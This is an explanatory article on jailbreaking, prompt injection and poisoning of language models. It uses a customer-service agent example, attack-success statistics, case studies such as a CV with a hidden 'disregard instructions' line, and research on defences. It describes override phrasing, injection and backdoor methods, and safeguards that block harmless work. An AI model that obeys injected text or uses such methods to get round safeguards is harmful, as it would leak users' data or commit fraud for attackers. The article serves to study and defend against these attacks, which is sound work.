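# Jailbreaking, prompt injection and poisoning of language models: how the attacks differ and how organisations defend against them

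## How a language model product is built and where outsiders can reach it

Jailbreaking, prompt injection and poisoning are attacks on large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each makes a model produce text or take an action that the people who built or run it did not want. The attacks differ in who carries them out and where the attacker's words or files get in, so it helps to know the parts of a language model product.

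Suppose an online furniture shop uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders, sends email and can issue small refunds. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The shop therefore builds its agent on another company's model. That company is the model's maker, and the shop is the deployer, the organisation that adapts a model and puts it to use.

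### Training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the maker runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, mostly text from the public web, and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, a base model, can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

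Hardly anyone who wrote this text had a model in mind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model, states that Anthropic trained it on openly available material from the web, on datasets both public and private, and on data that other models had produced. Anthropic's crawler, the program that collects web pages, does not access pages behind a password or a login, and the company removes duplicates and filters the rest. The crawler can still collect public pages that strangers put online. In October 2025 Anthropic, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, warned that anyone who publishes a blog post may be writing training data, and reported that 250 planted documents were enough to give test models a hidden behaviour. The shop's customers and competitors can all publish such pages, though none can be sure that a crawler will collect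 a given page or that the page will pass the filters.

The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) illustrates this with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. People wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the base model to imitate them. People then compared answers and marked the better ones, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict their choices. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the first model so that the second would score its answers highly. Training on these comparisons is called preference training, and developers use it, along with example answers, to teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

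Far fewer outsiders can reach this stage. Anthropic, for example, hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and to test the model with hostile requests. A dishonest worker or a dataset supplier could do damage here.

The shop may do its own fine-tuning on a few thousand old support conversations so that the agent learns the house style. Customers wrote half of each conversation. If the shop retrains each month on new chats, customers can add text to its training data directly, without relying on a web crawler to collect it.

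### What the model receives at work

After training, the weights stay fixed until somebody trains the model again, so whatever the agent needs to know about the shop arrives as text with each request. All the text a model receives when it produces an answer is called its context. The system prompt comes first and contains the standing instructions, including the shop's name, the tone to take and the largest refund the agent may issue without asking staff. The customer's message follows. A search program then finds documents relevant to the question and adds them to the context, a technique called retrieval.

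The model uses tools through the same text. When a customer asks where their sofa is, the model produces a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software looks up the order and adds the record to the context. The model then produces either an answer or another request, perhaps to email the carrier. A language model that acts through tools is called an agent. Each round adds more text to the context, and much of it comes from people the shop doesn't know.

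| Part of the context | Who writes it | How an outsider's words get in |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The shop | Only through a break-in or a careless employee |
| Chat message | The customer | Anyone can open the chat window |
| Product pages | Shop staff | Suppliers send in descriptions |
| Product reviews | Customers | Anyone with an account can post one |
| Order record | The shop's database | Customers fill in free-text fields, such as delivery notes |
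| Email and attachments | The sender | Anyone who knows the address can write |
| Web pages that a tool fetches | The site's owner | Visitors may be able to comment |

Before any of this reaches the model, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence. The model computes the next token from everything before it, adds that token to the end and repeats. It has no separate input for the shop's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with a database, where a programmer can send the command and the customer's data separately and the database engine will never run the data as a command. In a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", so the model does not distinguish commands from data in this way.

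Makers train models to give priority to the system prompt, and deployers can label outside text. Both measures make a model less likely to follow an instruction in a delivery note, for example. But David C argues that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in language model applications to instructions and data sharing a single channel.

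The harm an attack can do depends on the tools the agent can use. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker will do the worst that direct access to those tools would allow. If the shop's agent could only answer questions, the worst result would be a false or embarrassing answer. Because it can also send email and move money, the shop has to plan for leaked addresses and fraudulent refunds.

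### Renting a model or downloading one

The shop can rent a model, in which case the maker keeps the weights on its own computers and the shop's software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). For example, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens sent to Claude Fable 5.2 and $40 per million tokens the model produces, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also decides which requests its safeguards block. It offers the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos, only to organisations that apply to use it for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

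The shop adapts a rented model mostly through text. It writes the system prompt, chooses the documents for retrieval and connects the tools. Some makers also offer hosted fine-tuning, where the customer uploads examples and the maker runs the training. The shop never handles the weights, so it doesn't have to check model files. But it has to take the earlier training on trust, because most makers disclose little about their data, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.

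The alternative is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The shop can retrain it at will and keep customers' messages on its own machines. But it also takes on work that the maker of a rented model would do. Requests go unscreened unless the shop installs a filter, and no one guarantees that the model file is safe. NIST observes that deployers often use models that a third party has trained or fine-tuned. A malicious third party can build harmful behaviour into such a model before passing it on. Attackers can also download the same weights and study them at leisure.

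Rented and open models are also repaired differently. The maker of a rented model can correct a flaw once for every customer. After an open release, the maker cannot take back its choices about training data and has trouble tracing the copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) centres its advice on these two points. A shop that runs an open model has to hear about the flaw and replace its own copy. On either route, though, the shop's instructions and the strangers' text reach the model as one sequence.

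### How testers count successful attacks

Researchers and companies measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which it achieves its aim. "Attempts or test cases" covers a large difference. Suppose a tester sends each of 100 harmful requests to a model 50 times. The tester can report the share of the 5,000 answers that were harmful, or the share of the 100 requests that drew a harmful answer at least once. If every try succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

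1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each try has a 1% chance of success, 90 tries give about a 60% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the same 1% in *Comparison requires valid measurement* and calculate a 98% chance for 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which other researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Those researchers had generated 392 answers to each request with their own method and judged the most promising one, but had generated only one answer with the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and, without rewording them, sampled 50 answers to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model, at a setting that makes its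 output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in that other study had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. Much of a jailbreak method's apparent success may therefore come from sampling many answers.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a second model graded the content of the answers. In 31 of 50 answers that the researchers reviewed, the attacked model had only translated the request back into English.

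Real attempts are not independent of one another, either. The security firm Gray Swan tested strong prompt injections on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula would predict 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The gap probably arose because the test cases varied in difficulty, so that attacks succeeded early on some and failed all hundred times on others.

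An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it, rather than just repeating it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models working as web-browsing agents. Injections with fixed wording succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, revised in response to what the agent did, the rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 95.41% against Kimi K2. GPT-5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 against the fixed wording (0.49% against 2.05%) but much worse against the revised attacks (65.23%), so a deployer who chose between the two on the fixed-wording results would have picked the one more vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

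Attack success also depends on the task, so a coding test would be a poor guide to the risk at the furniture shop's email desk. When attackers aimed to change something in an application, the closest case to a fraudulent refund, even the revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded only 7.90% of the time. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed. When that model operated a computer through the screen without added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, according to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat.

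Some makers now publish both counts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that single attempts by an automated attacker rarely succeeded, but that a persistent search could still find an attack that worked in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. Which count matters to the shop depends on who is attacking. A customer at the chat window can keep trying, so the chance of at least one success matters. Someone who emails the same hidden instruction to a thousand companies gets one try at each, and at a success rate of 1% the attack will succeed at about ten of them.

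### The three attacks on the shop's agent

Security engineers classify the damage from an attack as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it, and it is lost when the shop's agent emails one customer's address to another. Integrity means that the system does what its operators set it up to do, and it is lost when the agent refunds a sofa that nobody returned. Availability means that the service works when people need it, and it is lost when the agent answers every question with gibberish. For models that generate text or images, NIST adds a separate attacker aim, misuse enablement, which means getting round the restrictions on what the model will produce.

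In a jailbreak, a customer types something into the chat window that gets the model to produce content its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon.

The prompt for a shop's AI agent can combine the shop's trusted instructions with untrusted text. In prompt injection, the model follows the untrusted text as though it were an instruction. The attack is indirect when the text comes from somebody with no access to the agent, for example through a product review or an emailed invoice.

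Poisoning changes the model itself. In data poisoning, an attacker gets examples into the model's training data by placing them on a web page or in a support chat. In model poisoning, the attacker directly changes the model's weights or files before the shop downloads or deploys them.

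## Jailbreaking, where a user gets past a model's refusals

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the target is the maker's policy on what the model may produce. If the attack succeeds, the user gets content that the policy forbids, such as malware or instructions for making a nerve agent. If a customer does this in the furniture shop's chat window, the customer receives text they asked for, and the shop's agent has not emailed anyone or issued a refund.

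Some jailbreaks work on only one narrow kind of request. Others, called universal jailbreaks, work on a wide range of harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Developers defend against both kinds in layers. They train the model to refuse, run separate programs that screen requests and answers, and search past conversations for signs of misuse.

### Why trained refusals fail

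Fine-tuning makes a model likely to refuse a harmful request, but doesn't guarantee a refusal. The best-known explanation of the failures comes from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to be helpful as well as safe, and penalise it for refusing harmless instructions. An attacker can word a harmful request so that the model's helpfulness training outweighs its safety training, for example by presenting the request as part of a lesson. Mismatched generalization means that safety training covers less than the model can do. Pretraining uses an enormous range of text and safety training uses far fewer examples, so the model may understand a request in a rare language or a code but not refuse it, because its safety training contained nothing similar.

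Later work gives this account some support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested mismatched generalization by combining attack techniques, and reported that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together. But Nguyen and colleagues' translation tests showed that a model can fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the 2023 account as a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for failure are insufficiently understood.

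More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that a weaker monitoring program does not. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences.

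### How much work a jailbreak takes

AISI reported finding a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but some systems had become much harder to break. It compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first model, but more than seven hours to break the second, which required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

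Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, though, and AISI often found models much easier to jailbreak for other purposes. Models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much it costs to find a jailbreak. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, then tried them on four leading models. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

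| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference against the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in only one of the five areas, biology, where experts found ten universal jailbreaks in the older model and none in the newer one. The security company F5 (2026) also ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

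The dollar figures apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that change in response to the target's answers. This could matter a great deal, because revised attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones in the *BrowseSafe++* tests of prompt injection. The omission may also help explain why AISI's experts, who can spend hours on one system, broke every model they tried, while FAR.AI found no successful attack on two of the four models it tested.

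Outside testers can't always examine a model's safeguards before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (September 2026), AISI did not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch, so it had no chance to find weaknesses for Anthropic to fix first.

### What classifiers achieve and what they cost

AISI links the recent progress to extra layers of defence, including classifiers. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. The maker must decide how suspicious a request has to look before the classifier blocks it. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless work.

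Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company makes this choice for cybersecurity. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. A weak jailbreak may get a request in the margin past the classifier, but the answer is unlikely to be dangerous. An attacker needs a stronger jailbreak to reach the content Anthropic most wants to block.

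Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The share is probably higher for people who work in security. Anthropic intends the classifiers to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, because a classifier can't verify that permission. They also block a large fraction of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

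Classifiers can also lower a model's performance on ordinary programming tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) points out that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, than Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards that triggered on tasks with no cybersecurity content. The fallback model that takes over when a classifier triggers may also be easier to attack, since every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on it.

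A product with classifiers can resist serious jailbreaks even if its model's trained refusals have weakened. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the underlying model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat site improved the model's behaviour, but deployers that write their own system prompts have to add such instructions themselves.

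### How one jailbreak took a model away from everyone

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

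Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because every other model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the comparison helps show how much an attacker would have gained. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and users had already complained that the model was too restrictive, as The Decoder reported.

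The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale for cybersecurity, from informational to critical. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it.

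A jailbreak's severity can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe if no other tool could find the flaw at the time. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would rank at the bottom of the scale.

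### Open-weight models

Classifiers and later repairs work only while the maker controls the computers that run the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers and fine-tune their copy until it stops refusing. AISI describes this fine-tuning as cheap and possible with basic techniques.

A user who removes refusals in this way changes the model's weights rather than its input, so this is not strictly a jailbreak. The effect also lasts longer, because the altered copy answers harmful requests in every later conversation. An attacker who wants to harm other users can instead hide a backdoor in the model that switches refusals off when a trigger appears, which is a form of poisoning.

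The safety of an open-weight model therefore depends much more on what the model can do. Developers could leave certain harmful material out of the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous skill. AISI reports early evidence that this can work while preserving useful abilities, but it is unclear how precisely developers can do it.

Open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported in July that AISI had found two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to have cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Strong safeguards on closed models can still delay misuse of the newest abilities, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. AISI calls this time an adaptation buffer, and these figures suggest that it lasts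 months for cyber abilities.

### Whether jailbreaking is simple

A user can jailbreak a model from an ordinary chat window, without access to training data or the shop's systems. Some of the building blocks that worked in FAR.AI's tests take about fifteen minutes to find with a search engine, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The effect is usually short-lived because the conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so the next customer gets the same model as before.

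Finding a jailbreak for a well-protected model is much harder, as AISI's seven-hour test shows. Once somebody has found one, other people may be able to use it with far less skill. Makers try to prevent this by blocking prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues adapted published methods because they expected exact copies to work less well.

The attack is also simpler when the attacker doesn't need a particular model. Someone who only wants a harmful answer can try several models and use the least protected one that knows enough to give it. Fable 5's defences don't stop that person from turning to Grok 4.5, where FAR.AI put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for cyber requests at $24.

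### Who is harmed

When someone jailbreaks a model to get dangerous knowledge, the people most at risk are usually outside the conversation. If a customer gets weapon instructions from the furniture shop's agent, the potential victims are the people the customer wants to hurt, who may have no connection with the shop or the model's maker.

The danger of a jailbreak depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere. AISI asked people without scientific expertise to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol of those who used only the internet. Writing a protocol is only one step towards making a weapon, but the result suggests that a model can reduce the need for specialist training. Experienced attackers may also benefit. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards,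 could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

The newest models save experts a great deal of time, though the resulting work still has serious flaws. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an Anthropic exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, but no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

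The same jailbreak may do little direct damage to the shop, because the agent can produce weapon instructions without opening another customer's order, sending an email or issuing a refund. The shop pays for the tokens and may face bad publicity if the customer posts the answer online. It could also temporarily lose access to the model, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, even if the jailbreak happened somewhere else.

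## Prompt injection, where a model obeys text from outside

Prompt injection lets an attacker use an AI agent's tools by getting the agent to follow untrusted text as an instruction. The instruction can be an ordinary one, such as a request to forward an email, so it may never trigger the refusals that developers train into a model.

### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that developers could pay to use. Goodside asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text was itself an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain such tricks, but the model still followed the instruction. Putting the text in quotation marks in a fixed format worked better, but somebody else later found a way around it.

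The attack had no common name until the next day, when the software developer Simon Willison proposed "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, four months before Goodside described it. Preamble published its account on September 22, ten days after Willison's post.

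Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar but older attack on databases. Many databases take commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a website visitor types, such as a username. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run it, and perhaps delete the list of users. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which leave a blank in the command for the visitor's text and treat it only as data.

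Willison hoped that language models would get something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had both slots, but it still followed instructions that arrived in the data slot. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he considered the two-slot solution extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models were designed at the time.

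In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts begun in 2022, Willison (2025) distinguishes the attack from jailbreaking by how the prompt was put together. An attack, however it is worded, is prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text. Someone who runs an open-weight model without a system prompt can jailbreak it, but there are no trusted instructions for an injection to override.

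Many people use the term more loosely. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, suggests that people who had never heard of SQL injection guessed that the name meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, describes treating jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection until learning otherwise in an online conversation. The confusion can put a deployer at risk. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures.

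### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction into the system. For example, a customer might tell the shop's agent to ignore its refund limit. Goodside's experiments also used direct injection.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect injection, in which somebody with no access to the system writes text that ends up in a model's prompt when the model searches the web or reads email. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the web page open in a user's browser, and text on that page that the user couldn't see influenced its answers.

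An attacker can put the instruction on a public page and wait for a search to find it, or email it to an address that an assistant reads. The attacker can also trick users into copying the text into a chat, in which case the user who enters the instruction is the victim of the attack.

Greshake and colleagues argued that prompt injection takes less technical skill and money than planting a backdoor in a model, and that the attacker needs almost no control over the model. They also observed that an attacker may not have to script each step, because a model given only a goal could sometimes generate its own messages to the user or search queries.

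Indirect injection also makes the user a potential victim. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent whether a sofa is comfortable, and the agent reads a product review that contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's address to the reviewer. The shop can't prevent this attack by banning abusive users, because the customer has done nothing wrong. It has to consider everyone who can write text that the agent reads.

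### A hidden instruction in a CV

David C illustrates indirect injection with a system that helps recruiters sort job applications. The attack could go as follows:

1. The developer writes an instruction that asks the model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements.
2. A candidate adds a line to their CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve them for interview. They hide the line, perhaps by using white text on a white page, so that a human reader sees an ordinary CV.
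3. The recruiter's software extracts all the text from the file, including the hidden line, and adds it to the developer's instruction.
4. The model receives two instructions that conflict, and it may follow the candidate's.
5. The software records the approval as if the model had assessed the CV.

The hidden line replaces the recruiter's task with a different one, even though the candidate never logs in to the system or messages the model. The candidate could also improve their score by inventing ten years of experience, but the model would still be doing the recruiter's task, only with false information.

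According to David C, the developer's mistake is to trust the answer "as if there were a robust boundary" between the request and the CV. Here the damage is probably one wasted interview. If the same system could open other candidates' files and send email, an applicant could use the hidden line to request those files instead.

### Why a complete fix may never exist

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection to argue that prompt injection may be a permanent problem. His first premise is that databases treat commands and data differently by design, even if a careless programmer ignores the difference.

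The second premise is that successful fixes enforce a separation between instructions and data. Parameterised queries do this in databases. David C gives a similar hardware example, in which some ARM processors tag areas of memory with their purpose and enforce the separation.

The third premise is that a language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

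If David C is right, an organisation has to plan for some attacks getting through, and shouldn't use a language model where it can't tolerate that risk. SQL injection shows what may happen if organisations don't. People first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on unprotected databases. It took about a decade of break-ins before better defaults made the attacks rare. He fears that the same thing will happen with language models, but without an equivalent of the parameterised query to stop the attacks.

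### The confused deputy

David C proposes that designers stop thinking of prompt injection as a form of code injection and treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase refers to an older security problem in which a program uses its special permissions on behalf of somebody who doesn't have them.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file where it would write debugging information.

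*The Confused Deputy*, a set of university lecture slides, explains that the compiler had permission to write to the system's billing file because it recorded how much computer time each customer used. Customers had no such permission. But when a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging information, the operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, so the compiler was able to overwrite the billing records. The compiler had permissions from both the customer and the system, and used the system's permission to carry out the customer's request.

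The incident convinced Hardy that computers needed capabilities, which combine the name of a file with the permission to use it. With capabilities, a customer who wants output in a certain file has to hand over their own permission to write to it. Customers have no such permission for the billing file, so the trick fails.

The furniture shop's agent is like the compiler. It can issue refunds and customers can't, so a customer who hides an instruction in a delivery note may get it to use the shop's authority for them. A compiler can keep an exact record of who granted each permission, but a language model can't reliably track who gave the instructions in its context, which is why David C calls it inherently confusable. He advises designers to rely mainly on permission checks that ordinary software can make outside the model.

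### Whether a model could learn the difference

Language models predict the next token and have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, but this does not prove that they can't learn one. They learn to tell English from French very well, although nobody builds that distinction in either. The boundary between instructions and data is harder to learn because an attacker can deliberately write data that looks like an instruction.

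Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to close the gap with a proof. A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and processes trusted and untrusted tokens in the same way. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of these vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, the lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

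½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different the vectors from the two sources are overall. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.9, even an ideal observer misidentifies the source 5% of the time. That 5% is an average, so an attacker could fool the observer more often by looking for text whose vectors fall in the overlap.

The two sources overlap at the model's input, because a word such as "you" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. But later layers combine each word's vector with information about its position and the surrounding text, so they might separate the sources completely. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains in those layers. Without that assumption, the formula doesn't rule out perfect separation. Their theorem also concerns a perfect guarantee, so it doesn't establish how rare training could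 make successful attacks.

Training has made simple attacks succeed much less often, as the *BrowseSafe++* results for fixed wording suggest, but it has worked badly against attackers who adapt. Willison describes an October 2025 study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. One of them, StruQ, is close to Willison's two-slot idea because it formats instructions and data separately and trains the model to follow only the instructions. Automated adaptive attacks succeeded against it 100% of the time. Against SecAlign, another trained defence, 5% of fixed attacks and 96% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

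### How models infer who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for this difference. A model can resist an injected command because the command resembles attacks seen in training, or because the model detects that it comes from a source with no authority. Recognising known attacks works well only until someone writes a new kind, whereas tracking the source would work however the command was worded.

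The software around a model adds tags to its context to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and which is the model's own reasoning or answer. Outsiders normally can't insert real tags. Developers train models to treat text with a user tag as a request and text with a tool tag as information.

Ye and colleagues built a probe to measure how much these tags affect a model's internal processing. They put copies of the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five kinds of tag, then trained a simple classifier to predict the tag from the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token. Because the wording was the same for every tag, the classifier could not use it to guess and had to learn the effect of the tag itself.

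The researchers first tried the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With correct tags, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Without tags, the figure was 83%. When they tagged the whole conversation as user text, it was still 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%. Writing style had almost the same effect inside the model as the tag, and outweighed the tag when the two conflicted.

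The researchers then tested four models on 200 real conversations, with user messages tagged as tool output. This setup resembles an indirect injection, where a web page contains a command that sounds like a user's. The probe still gave the messages a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

Ye and colleagues tested whether style also changes what a model does by combining harmful requests with fake passages of reasoning in the target model's own style. When a second model reworded the passages to remove the target's characteristic phrasing but keep the argument, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument mattered much less. Attacks with plausible justifications succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 60% for absurd ones.

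Ye and colleagues call this prompt injection because the fake passages imitate a more trusted source. It is closer to a jailbreak by Willison's definitions, since the user typed the whole attack to get a harmful answer. The result shows that style can affect whether a model refuses, but it is weaker evidence of whether an agent will follow instructions on a web page.

In a separate experiment, researchers asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, including who it said was speaking. They also used a probe to rate how much the command resembled user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text and 70% when it rated it most like user text. The surrounding text could have influenced the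 agent in other ways. But the pattern held even among versions that all claimed to come from the user, so the probe seems to measure more than whether the text makes that claim.

The probe required access to a model's internal activations, and the four models the researchers chose are much smaller than today's leading ones. Ye and colleagues say that leading closed models now mostly resist the fake reasoning. In their view, these models seem to have learned to distrust any text that looks like reasoning, including their own reasoning, rather than to track where text came from. They list as an open question whether better training could produce a model that does track it.

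### Building the difference into the model

Another approach is to change the model's design. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) suggests several designs that would protect better than labels in the text, including blocks of data that the model can't treat as instructions and outside software that decides which content may authorise an action.

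*ASIDE* (2025) provides the clearest experimental support for a new design, in which the deployer's software labels each part of the input as instruction or data. An email service, for example, might label incoming messages as data. The model then rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees, so the word "send" starts out with one vector in an instruction and another in an email. An outsider can't change this by writing in a different style.

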